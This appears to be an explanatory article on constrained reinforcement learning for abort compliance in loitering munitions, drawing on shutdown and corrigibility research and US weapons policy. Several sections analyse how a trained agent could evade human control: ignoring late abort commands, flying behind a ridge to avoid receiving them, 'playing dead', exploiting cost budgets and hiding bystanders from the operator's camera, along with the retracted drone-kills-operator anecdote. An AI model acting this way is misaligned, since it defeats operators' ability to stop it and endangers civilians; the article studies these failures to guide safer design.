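# Constrained reinforcement learning for abort compliance in autonomous weapons

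## Recall commands and constrained decision processes

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the software to make actions with higher rewards more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, and limits how high it may be on average. Engineers have studied it mainly for robots, self-driving cars and medical treatment, where a high reward does not make up for injuring someone. In principle, the same mathematics could apply to a weapon that may be ordered to stop after launch. The reward would be based on the mission, and each disobeyed order would count as a cost.

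An abort command is an instruction to a weapon already under way to break off, return or disarm. Manufacturers often call it a "wave-off". Recalls and vetoes are also abort commands.

### Munitions with an abort function

The clearest cases are loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a warhead, circle an area until a target appears, and then dive into the target. HAROP, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can stay in the air for nine hours. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes a remote operator who supervises the mission and can abort it. According to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an operator who calls off a dive before impact can send the same munition after another target while its endurance lasts.

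The US Army's requirements for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System, a missile that one soldier carries and flies, include a wave-off function. The January 2022 version, reproduced in GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade*, requires that the operator be able to wave the missile off and redirect it, with the mark set at four seconds before impact, and that the missile disarm itself when waved off. At the 100 mph dash speed given on the same page, a Switchblade 300 covers about 180 metres in four seconds. The requirements also include a separate command-destruct function. Seapower reported that the larger Switchblade 600 also has a wave-off, which operators can use at any time if they spot non-combatants too close to the target. *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*, AeroVironment's product page for the newest version, describes both a wave-off and software that autonomously detects and classifies people,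 vehicles, aircraft and ships.

Plenty of munitions have nothing of the kind. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, went through the older cases in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires a radar-guided missile, the missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, and nobody supervises any of this after launch. Some Ukrainian drones now fly the last kilometre on their own if jamming cuts the data link. No training method can make a weapon act on a command that never reaches it, though designers could have it break off whenever the link drops. (On a jammed battlefield that would hand the enemy an easy defence, which is the reason Ukrainian designers went the other way.)

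### What obedience costs a trained agent

The standard vocabulary is short. At each time step the agent is in a state, which for a munition might comprise its position, its speed, what its camera shows and whether an abort command has come in. It takes an action, such as turning, diving or disarming. A reward function returns a number for that action in that state. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions, and training consists of adjusting the policy. An episode is one complete run of the task from start to end, so for a weapon it is one sortie. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later: a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its face value. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected total,

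J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where r is the reward, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything random in the episode.

Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for destroying its target and 0 for anything else. An uninterrupted attack succeeds eight times in ten, and an abort command arrives in one sortie out of ten. (These numbers are invented, and for now γ is 1.) A policy that always obeys abort commands receives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per sortie, while one that always ignores them receives 0.80. Training on this reward therefore pushes the agent towards ignoring abort commands, even if it has no hostility or drive for self-preservation, because the reward includes no term for obeying them.

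If the munition can be reused, as HAROP can, the agent loses less reward by obeying a recall command, but it still loses some. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a second attack 100 steps after the first is worth only about 37 per cent as much.

This incentive became famous in 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In his story, the drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator gave the final go or no-go. A no-go kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for this, it attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

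None of this happened. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. The story is therefore no evidence of how trained agents behave, but it is a rather good illustration. Its first half follows the arithmetic above, with a more dramatic form of disobedience. In the second half, the trainers penalize one bad act but not a closely related one, which shows how a poorly chosen cost function can fail. The War Zone also asked why the imagined designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks outright, for example by geofencing. These two approaches correspond to two families of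 methods. One penalizes disobedience and relies on training to produce compliance, while the other makes the forbidden action unavailable to the agent.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Constrained reinforcement learning belongs to the first family. Its usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model keeps everything from the previous paragraphs and adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget d. The problem becomes:

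maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among all policies whose expected total cost is at most d. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Abort compliance means that the weapon breaks off within a stated time after an abort command is issued. The simplest cost for it would be 1 for each disobeyed command and 0 otherwise. The limit is then the highest average number of disobeyed commands per sortie that the designer will tolerate.

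The definition presupposes that at least one policy meets the budget. Altman showed that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is an optimal policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and do not change with time. That policy may have to randomise, because taking a fixed action in each state can exceed a budget that a mixture of actions meets exactly. If the problem is small and its dynamics are known, linear programming finds the optimum directly. Controlling a munition that steers by camera image is a large problem with partly unknown dynamics, so anyone training one would use an approximate method, most often a Lagrangian one.

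Lagrangian training alternates between improving the policy on reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times cost, and measuring the improved policy's cost. The multiplier rises if the measured cost is above the budget and falls, though never below zero, if it is under the budget.

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the penalty for each disobeyed command. Kushwaha and colleagues give its update as λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d), where α sets the size of the step. For the invented munition, ignoring every abort command now earns 0.80 − 0.1λ per sortie, since one sortie in ten brings a command to disobey, while obeying still earns 0.72. Obeying earns more once λ exceeds 0.8, the value of the forgone attack. A designer who wrote a fixed penalty into the reward would have to guess that figure in advance and guess again whenever the mission changed. A CMDP is attractive because the designer states how much disobedience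 is tolerable and training adjusts the penalty. One drawback is that the adjustment can overshoot and cycle.

The same example shows a drawback of giving the weapon a budget for disobedience. An attack has an 80 per cent chance of success at launch, but the chance may be 98 per cent four seconds before impact, with the target centred in the camera. With a penalty of 0.9 for disobeying, the best policy obeys an early abort command and ignores a late one. If the budget allows any disobedience, an optimiser will disobey when a strike is most likely to succeed, and that is when an operator would give a late abort command because someone has walked into the camera's view.

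Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a stricter constraint, which caps the cost at every time step with probability one. They call it challenging for learning and note that engineers often enforce it by external means such as safety filters.

### Whether any fielded weapon works this way

No fielded weapon appears to be publicly known to have been developed with constrained reinforcement learning. In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz said that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s, and he described the software in most of them as deterministic, "good old-fashioned AI". His example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles are coming in. For newer weapons he described image classifiers: the munition flies to an area, compares what it sees with a library of permitted targets and attacks on a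 match. Training such a classifier to recognise a tank does not teach it whether to obey an abort command. IAI and AeroVironment advertise abort functions but do not suggest that the response to an abort command is learned.

This is weaker evidence than a denial would be, because armed forces and manufacturers have little reason to publish training methods. Still, on this evidence, a CMDP for abort compliance is a hypothetical design. In a conventional munition, a wave-off can be an ordinary programmed function that engineers can inspect and test. The difficulty arises when a learned policy determines how the command affects the control surfaces.

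### What US policy asks for

The central US text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It is more specific about ending an attack. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Termination under this rule is a self-imposed abort, because it is triggered by the weapon's own failure to stay within limits and nobody has to send a command.

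US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the interface to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. Where a weapon uses AI, the department's "Governable" principle also requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. "Operator-supervised" autonomous weapons must let an operator intervene and terminate engagements before damage reaches unacceptable levels. But these are only some of the weapons the directive defines as autonomous, and no clause requires all of them to accept an abort command mid-attack. Read literally, the "Governable" principle covers malfunctions, so it would not apply when a commander wants to stop a strike because a school bus has appeared.

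A strike munition with a learned policy would normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Retraining could require another review, since a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms does. The department asks for "sufficient confidence" in the weapon's reliability but gives no figure. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not achieving the lowest possible risk. A CMDP budget similarly permits a rate of failures above zero, traded off against mission performance. Certification figures would be needed to put a number on either.

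Horowitz cautioned that the directive regulates only how the department develops and fields such weapons. Whether a human takes a substantive part in a given decision to use force depends on separate guidance, which department lawyers write based on treaty obligations.

Two 2026 documents have changed the policy context of the directive, and accounts of them conflict. On January 9 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memorandum. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises it as a wartime-speed programme centred on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes its statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the memorandum lists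 test and evaluation among the obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board may waive. For a learned policy, this could matter more than any change in the wording about human judgment, because testing is how anyone would find out whether the policy complies with a recall command.

The human-judgment requirement probably remains in force despite the memorandum. Bloomberg News described it as still in force in a June 2026 report carried by NDTV, whereas Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memorandum also "apparently removed" it. Bloomberg's account is later, Human Rights Watch hedged its claim, and omitting a phrase from a strategy memorandum does not repeal a directive that contains it.

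The second document is a revision of the doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg reviewed a copy. The revision describes current practice as systems in which a human initiates actions, and anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, which can select and fire at targets autonomously, unless "AI" excludes older deterministic systems. The passage is in a chapter on the future and does not order any system to be built. If US forces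 did make this move, abort commands would matter much more than they do now, because a person who initiates an attack can prevent it by doing nothing, whereas a person who only monitors has to send an order and rely on the weapon to follow it.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), called for annual reviews to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. The deadline fell in September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

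### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International law has no dedicated rule on any of this. The forum for one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. As Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), member states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted concluded by the end of 2026.

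About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's consensus rule lets a single objection block a measure. Before the conference, the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, as Anews noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but had left its legal status open. In the meantime, existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. The conference did not settle how far those duties require a weapon to be stoppable after launch.

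## How abort compliance would be written as a cost budget

In a constrained Markov decision process, the cost depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include the abort command before a designer can penalize ignoring it. Two extra variables are enough: a flag that is 0 at launch and switches to 1 when the weapon receives an abort command, and a clock that counts the steps since the flag switched. Without the clock, a weapon that has just received the command and one that has kept diving for ten seconds since receiving it could be in the same state, and no cost function could penalize only the second.

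The designer then sets a deadline of K steps for breaking off. The cost is 1 if the weapon strikes while the flag is 1, or if it has not broken off when the clock reaches K. Otherwise, the cost is 0. Finally, the designer chooses the budget d.

### What to charge for

"Broken off" needs a strict definition, because a munition could turn away from its target and later turn back. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) modeled shutdown as a set of "safe states" that an agent cannot leave. They asked whether an agent that shuts down in one setting still does so in a slightly different one. They proved that, for near-optimal policies, a small enough change raises the bound on the average time to shutdown by at most one step, unless the agent can "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles a safe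 state but has a way out. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change, and it can produce a policy that never shuts down.

A munition that climbed away with its warhead armed would be playing dead, because it would appear to have aborted but could still attack. Disarming is closer to a safe state, as long as the policy has no action that re-arms the warhead. A reusable munition has to re-arm eventually, so re-arming should require new authorisation from the operator. Gunter and colleagues also point out that their definition lets an agent resist for a while if it shuts down later, which the deadline K does not allow.

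Commands that arrive too late to obey cause a different problem. If an abort command arrives half a second before impact in one sortie in a thousand, the resulting strikes use up a budget of 0.001 however well the policy behaves otherwise. The designer could exempt commands that arrive less than four seconds before impact, the threshold in the US Army's wave-off requirement. But then a policy can increase the exempt share of the dive by diving faster. The last four seconds make up 10 per cent of a 40-second dive and 20 per cent of a 20-second one.

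The designer also has to decide whether a violation adds cost once per sortie or at every step. A per-episode indicator adds cost at most once per sortie, which requires one more variable to record that the cost has been added. The average cost is then the probability that a sortie contains a violation, so a budget of 0.001 allows one such sortie in a thousand. A per-step cost is added for every step past the deadline. This gives training a more informative signal, because the cost falls when a policy improves from 40 steps late to 10, while the indicator stays at 1.

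The per-step cost can penalize a strike less than a harmless delay. A munition that takes 200 steps too long to turn away, and harms nobody, incurs a cost of 200. A munition that hits its target two steps past the deadline incurs a cost of 2, because the explosion ends the episode. A budget of 0.001 therefore allows the slow turn once in 200,000 sorties or the strike once in 2,000. Every violating sortie incurs a cost of at least 1, so the probability of a violation stays within the budget, but the remaining violations will tend to be quick strikes. Separate costs for strikes and slow withdrawals would avoid this. The examples below use the per-episode indicator.

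### Rare commands dilute the budget

With one command at most per sortie, the expected cost is a product:

expected cost = P(abort command) × P(disobedience, given a command).

Suppose that abort commands come in 2 per cent of sorties. A budget of 0.001 violations per sortie then permits the weapon to disobey 5 per cent of those commands, since 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Reading the budget as 99.9 per cent compliance with abort commands would understate the permitted rate of disobedience by a factor of fifty. The violation rate also depends on where the weapon flies. If the same policy is used in a crowded city where operators order aborts in 20 per cent of sorties, violations occur in 1 per cent of sorties, which is ten times the budget.

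The obvious repair is a conditional budget, which limits the share of commands disobeyed to some δ. This still fits the standard model. Multiplying both sides of P(disobedience, given a command) ≤ δ by the probability of a command gives

E[violations] − δ E[commands] ≤ 0,

which is an ordinary constraint with a budget of zero, a cost of 1 for each violation and a credit of δ for each command received.

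A policy can exploit the credit, though. With δ at 0.05, nineteen obeyed commands offset one disobeyed command. A policy could earn credit by making early runs at obviously wrong objects, which the operator aborts at no loss to the mission, and use it to disobey a late abort command against a good target. The conditional budget also leaves training short of data. If abort commands occur in 2 per cent of sorties and δ is 0.001, a policy exactly at its limit commits an average of one violation in 50,000 sorties.

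### Late violations shrink under discounting

The standard definition discounts costs the same way as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts for 0.99^300, or about 0.049. If every sortie included an abort command with its deadline at step 300, a discounted budget of 0.01 would permit the weapon to disobey about 20 per cent of those commands.

The effects of dilution and discounting multiply. In the earlier case, commands arrive in 2 per cent of sorties and the budget is 0.001. If the policy disobeys every command and all the violations fall at step 300, where the discounted weight is 0.049, the cost is 0.02 × 0.049 = 0.00098, which is within the budget. At ten steps per second, step 300 is only half a minute into the flight. At the end of a nine-hour HAROP flight, even at one step per second, the weight of a violation is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

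The discounting problem is easy to fix in theory. Because a sortie ends, its undiscounted total cost is finite, so the designer can set the discount factor for costs to 1 while leaving the one for rewards at 0.99. This makes training noisier, because the algorithm must then predict costs over the whole remaining flight from limited experience.

### Lowering the cost by avoiding the command

So far the probability of receiving a command has been fixed, but in practice the weapon's flight path affects it. In the earlier invented example, with a command in one sortie out of ten, obeying every command earns 0.72 per sortie and ignoring them all earns 0.80. If the example also includes a low route behind a ridge that blocks the radio link throughout the attack, a munition that takes this route receives no commands. Its flag therefore never switches, its cost is zero, and it earns 0.80.

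This policy satisfies any budget, even zero, and beats the policy that flies in the open and obeys. The Lagrange multiplier cannot correct it, because a measured cost of zero drives the multiplier down. Tightening the budget makes hiding more attractive. With a budget of 0.1, the munition could earn 0.80 in the open by disobeying every command, but with a budget of zero it can earn that much only by hiding behind the ridge. It could get the same result by striking before the operator has time to decide, or by flying an approach that keeps a nearby street out of the camera's view.

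Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that something like this holds for almost any goal. A goal that takes time is at risk for as long as people can call it off. If X is what the agent would achieve without an override, v the probability of an override and L the expected loss when one happens, the agent achieves X − vL on average. For the munition, X = 0.80, v = 0.1 and L = 0.8, which gives 0.72 again. Anything that lowers v therefore helps the agent, whatever its goal is.

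An agent could comply and accept the loss, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the override, remove them, or bypass them by reaching its goal in a way that doesn't depend on a human decision. Clark compares each alternative with compliance by weighing the loss it would recover against the reward given up to carry it out and the risk that it provokes an intervention. The ridge route is a bypass. If it always works and nobody reacts, the munition gains by taking it whenever the route itself reduces its reward by less than 0.08.

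The argument has narrow conditions, and Clark concedes that with all of them attached it is "nearly analytic". It gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and where no avoiding action is worthwhile, the loss is "a regret, not a plan". Most importantly, it applies only to an agent that credits an override with no corrective value. A reward of 1 for a destroyed target, regardless of who is standing beside it, meets that condition. Suppose the reward also subtracts 2 for a successful strike that hits a bystander, and that half of all abort commands are given because of a bystander. Ignoring a command then earns 0.8 × (1 − 2 × 0.5) = 0 on average, the same as obeying, and with any heavier penalty obeying earns more even without a cost function. These are averages, though, and ignoring the command still earns more when the munition's own camera shows an empty street.

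Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is sceptical of general arguments that agents will resist shutdown. The paper is concerned with their use in predicting existential catastrophe, but one of its objections also applies to abort compliance: an agent's preferences can change when it is given a command. A dog that would rather eat food it has found in the street still drops it when told to. Theorems about agents that tamper with their shutdown buttons describe only the preferences an agent has without a command.

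A cost on disobedience trains a policy to prefer complying once it has received an abort command. It doesn't change the policy's preference about whether to receive the command, which is what sends the munition behind the ridge, where the signal can't reach it. Thorstad expects many agents to treat a shutdown request as a credible warning or to care about human preferences in general, but training a policy only to hit targets gives it no incentive to do either.

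### Whether a single reward could do the job

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can ensure corrigibility across a certain class of problems, so a designer cannot rely on a better reward to replace constraints there. A corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown without resisting it or influencing whether it is ordered. Every problem in the class has a shutdown action that gives zero reward from then on, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one, and some catastrophic states that the reward wrongly scores as positive. The agent continues operating whenever it expects more than zero reward from doing so. It tampers whenever it can, because tampering yields more reward than any honest course. If a large enough reward can be reached through a catastrophic state, the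 best policy goes through that state.

Most of the result follows from its assumptions, which fit a munition badly. If the reward subtracts more for disobeying a command than it gives for the attack, continuing has negative value, so the agent shuts down. A munition in flight also cannot rewrite its reward, because the reward exists only in training. The ridge is a better objection to a single reward, since even an enormous penalty for disobedience has no effect on a policy that never receives a command.

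Nayebi instead proposes five scores, ranked by weight: deference to the human, keeping the off switch reachable, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task outweighs a loss of deference. This works for a single decision. Over many steps, the proof must compare the gain from correcting one disobedient step with the worst-case loss from later steps. Raising the deference weight by 1 adds 2 to the gain but 2γ/(1 − γ) to the worst-case loss, which is 198 at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99.

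Nayebi accepts that larger weights cannot satisfy the condition once the discount factor γ reaches one half, and suggests clipping rewards. Clipping the task reward would not be enough, because the deference weight alone makes the allowance larger than the gain. The multi-step proof therefore covers only agents that give little weight to future rewards. When γ is one half, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one.

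### Obedience when someone imposes the command

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a definition of obedience that does not depend on how often commands occur. In their model, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the agent has shut down. An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" means that someone imposes the request from outside, regardless of what the agent did beforehand to make it more or less likely. A weaker version, obedience "on distribution", requires only that P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, meaning that the agent obeys every request that actually occurs. A munition that would ignore an abort request still satisfies the weaker version if its operator never sees a reason to send one.

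H is the request as the human makes it, which suggests changing the cost function so that the flag switches when the operator sends a command, whether or not the weapon receives it. A simulator can record both sending and receipt, and the cost can depend on a variable that the policy cannot observe. The ridge route then has an average cost of 0.1 per sortie, because the operator still sends a command one time in ten and the munition flies on.

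Carey and Everitt argue that obedience is not enough, because an agent could obey every shutdown request and still prevent the human from making one. They add two conditions. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever the information they have implies that carrying on is worse than shutting down. Caution means that shutting down does no harm on average, which stops an agent from making itself indispensable. For example, a munition is not cautious if it loiters above a row of houses and would fall on them if disarmed. They call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, and prove that its average outcome for the human is at least as good as a neutral one.

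The constrained-optimisation algorithm turns the definition of shutdown instructability into a training problem close to a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It maximises expected reward subject to three constraints: the human is vigilant with probability one, the agent is obedient with probability one, and shutting down has a non-negative expected value for the human. If any policy meets all three, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable one. The proof is one line long because the constraints are the definition, so all the difficulty lies in evaluating them.

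Carey and Everitt admit this. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, a complete account of how good or bad each outcome is for the human. A designer who had that function could train the agent to maximise it directly and would have little use for instructions. The ability to shut an agent down is also meant to guard against mistakes in exactly such a function. Obedience needs only a definition of shutdown, so it is the one part of the algorithm that a weapon designer could write down today.

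They also have a reason for requiring obedience with probability one. If a policy disobeys in even one rare situation, their proof constructs a human who gives the order in just that situation and is harmed so much by the disobedience that shutting the agent down at the start would have been better. Any budget above zero therefore fails this worst-case standard. An armed force that could put a ceiling on the harm of a wrong strike might reasonably accept a weaker standard, but a designer who sets d at 0.001 gives up the theorem's guarantee.

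### Forced aborts and a cost on losing the link

A simulator can imitate the "do" directly by sending an abort command from the operator's position at a random time in some training sorties, whatever the munition is doing. The budget applies only to those sorties. Each one contains a command, so the rarity of commands no longer dilutes the cost, and a munition behind the ridge incurs cost for flying on. The munition also cannot earn credit by provoking easy commands, because its behaviour does not affect when they are sent.

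If forced commands arrive at uniformly random times in a 60-second attack, on average only one in fifteen falls between eight and four seconds before impact. With an overall budget of 5 per cent disobedience, the munition can ignore 75 per cent of the commands in that window if it obeys all the others. The designer can set a separate cost and budget for each time window, kind of target or kind of weather, but someone has to identify those categories first.

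How a policy behaves in situations that nobody deliberately created in training depends on how well it generalises. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems generalise well, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino one. A policy trained in one simulator on one task has far less experience to generalise from.

Forced commands also leave the ordinary sorties unchanged, and in those the munition still gains if the operator has no reason to intervene. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, removes these sorties from training. In the version that Carey and Everitt analyse, the agent maximises its average normal reward when someone imposes "no shutdown request", minus a large average penalty for failing to shut down when someone imposes a request. Neither average depends on the human's real decision, so the agent gains nothing by influencing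 it. They show that the agent is shutdown instructable if the penalty is large enough, an obedient policy exists, and indifference is enough to ensure vigilance and caution.

That proviso about vigilance is the weak point, because an indifferent munition has no incentive to inform its operator, even though it also has none to deceive them. If an approach that keeps the street out of the camera's view succeeds 81 per cent of the time and one that shows the street succeeds 80 per cent, training selects the first, and the operator never sees the person who would have prompted an abort command.

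A direct cost on losing the link is cruder, but engineers could measure it in real test flights as well as in simulation, without sending any commands. The cost might be 1 for each sortie in which an armed munition goes more than a second without contact. However, enemy jamming would add the same cost and could make the budget impossible to meet. Nayebi's score for keeping the switch reachable could avoid this problem, because it measures how much an action changes the predicted chance that the switch works. If jamming has already cut the link, flying on doesn't change that chance, so it adds no cost. As written, the score penalises changes in either direction, so a munition that climbed out of a jammed valley to regain contact would be penalised. It would be better to penalise only reductions.

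Even with a working link, the operator depends on what the camera shows. A designer could add a cost for starting a dive before the target area has been in view for, say, ten seconds. However, a policy could meet that requirement by filming only the roof for ten seconds, without showing the operator the street.

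## What the theory guarantees: compliance on average

Solving a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) directly is awkward, because one change to a policy affects everything that happens afterwards. A munition that banks left at launch meets different states for the rest of the sortie. Theorists avoid the problem by describing a policy through how often it produces each combination of state and action. These frequencies make up its occupancy measure:

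x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The expected total reward is then the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected total cost is the same expression with c in place of r. Both are weighted sums of the frequencies, however complicated the policy is.

### The linear program and its corners

Not every set of frequencies is possible. They cannot be negative, and they have to balance: the munition can only be in a state as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. As Kushwaha and colleagues write the condition, for every state s,

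Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all earlier states s′ and actions a′. Maximising a weighted sum under conditions like these is a linear program. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s then gives the probability of taking action a there, so the solution can be turned back into a policy.

The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Without a budget, at least one corner is optimal. A budget cuts off part of the solid and creates new corners along the old edges. Each new corner lies between two deterministic policies, so it represents a policy that randomises. With a single budget, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

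### How an optimal policy spends its budget

Suppose that munitions receive abort commands while attacking trucks, howitzers and missile launchers. Trucks account for 90 per cent of the commands, howitzers for 8 per cent and launchers for 2 per cent. Carrying on earns an expected reward of 1 against a truck, 5 against a howitzer and 20 against a launcher, while obeying earns nothing. The designer lets the munition disobey 5 per cent of all abort commands. (The numbers are invented, and every sortie in the example contains one command.)

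Each disobeyed command uses the same amount of budget, so the best policy first disobeys the commands where obeying would lose the most reward. It disobeys every abort against a launcher, which uses 2 of the 5 percentage points. It uses the other 3 to disobey 37.5 per cent of the aborts against howitzers, and it always obeys when the target is a truck. This policy earns 0.02 × 20 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.55 per aborted sortie. A policy that disobeyed 5 per cent of commands regardless of target would earn only 0.085.

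The operator's reason for the abort has no effect on this ordering unless the reward or a separate cost includes it. A launcher beside a hospital is still worth 20 to the munition, and a truck in an empty field is worth 1. The munition therefore ignores the abort that would protect the patients and obeys the one that protects nobody. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) describes the general problem that an optimal CMDP policy can combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent behaviour that is too cautious.

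An optimal policy also uses the whole budget whenever further disobedience would increase reward. A designer might set a ceiling of 5 per cent and hope that training produces less disobedience than that, but in this case optimisation tends to push the rate up to the ceiling.

### Why no fixed price gives the same policy

Lagrangian training subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each disobeyed command, so ignoring an abort against a howitzer yields 5 − λ. With a penalty of 4, the munition ignores every abort against howitzers and launchers, which is 10 per cent of all commands. With a penalty of 6, it ignores only those against launchers, or 2 per cent. With a penalty of exactly 5, ignoring and obeying an abort against a howitzer yield the same reward, so the munition can disobey anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent of commands and still get the maximum penalized reward. The optimal policy for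 the constrained problem is one of the policies that reach this maximum, but the penalized reward does not distinguish it from the others.

Building the right penalty for disobedience into a single reward and solving the resulting ordinary decision problem may not solve the CMDP. This is because an ordinary problem always has a deterministic optimum, and a CMDP may not. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that this method works the "scalarization fallacy". In the example, the best deterministic policy within the budget disobeys only the launcher aborts and earns 0.40, while the policy that randomises on howitzers earns 0.55.

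The tie can be much worse than this. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves among three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the third. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step solves the problem. But with fixed rewards for visiting the two required regions, the agent either stays in one of them permanently or spends as much time as it can in the third. The correct policy is optimal only when both rewards equal 1, and then every other policy is optimal too.

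One remedy is to keep adjusting the penalty weight after training. The policy is trained to take the current weight as an input, and the system raises or lowers that weight during use according to the measured shortfall. With this method, the long-run average provably meets the requirements with probability one. That average is taken over unlimited time, so the proof does not guarantee compliance in any single episode.

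For munitions, the penalty for disobeying an abort command would have to carry over from sortie to sortie, perhaps across a whole fleet. Every munition attacking a howitzer would ignore its abort command until the penalty passed 5, and would obey after that. An operator's chance of stopping an attack would therefore depend on how many commands other munitions had recently disobeyed.

### The zero-duality-gap theorem

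Although a fixed price may not identify the right policy, it can still identify the right value. For any price λ, let

D(λ) = max over π of [ J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d) ].

A policy within the budget has J_c(π) ≤ d, so the second term never lowers its score. D(λ) is therefore at least as high as the best reward achievable within the budget. The lowest D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is the tightest such bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the optimum. In the example, D is 0.60 at λ = 4, 0.55 at λ = 5 and 0.58 at λ = 6. The optimal policy also earns 0.55, so the gap is zero.

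*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero under three assumptions, for continuous as well as finite states and actions. Rewards and costs must be bounded. The optimisation must range over all policies, including ones that no practical network can represent. Finally, at least one policy must keep costs strictly below the budget, which is known as the Slater condition.

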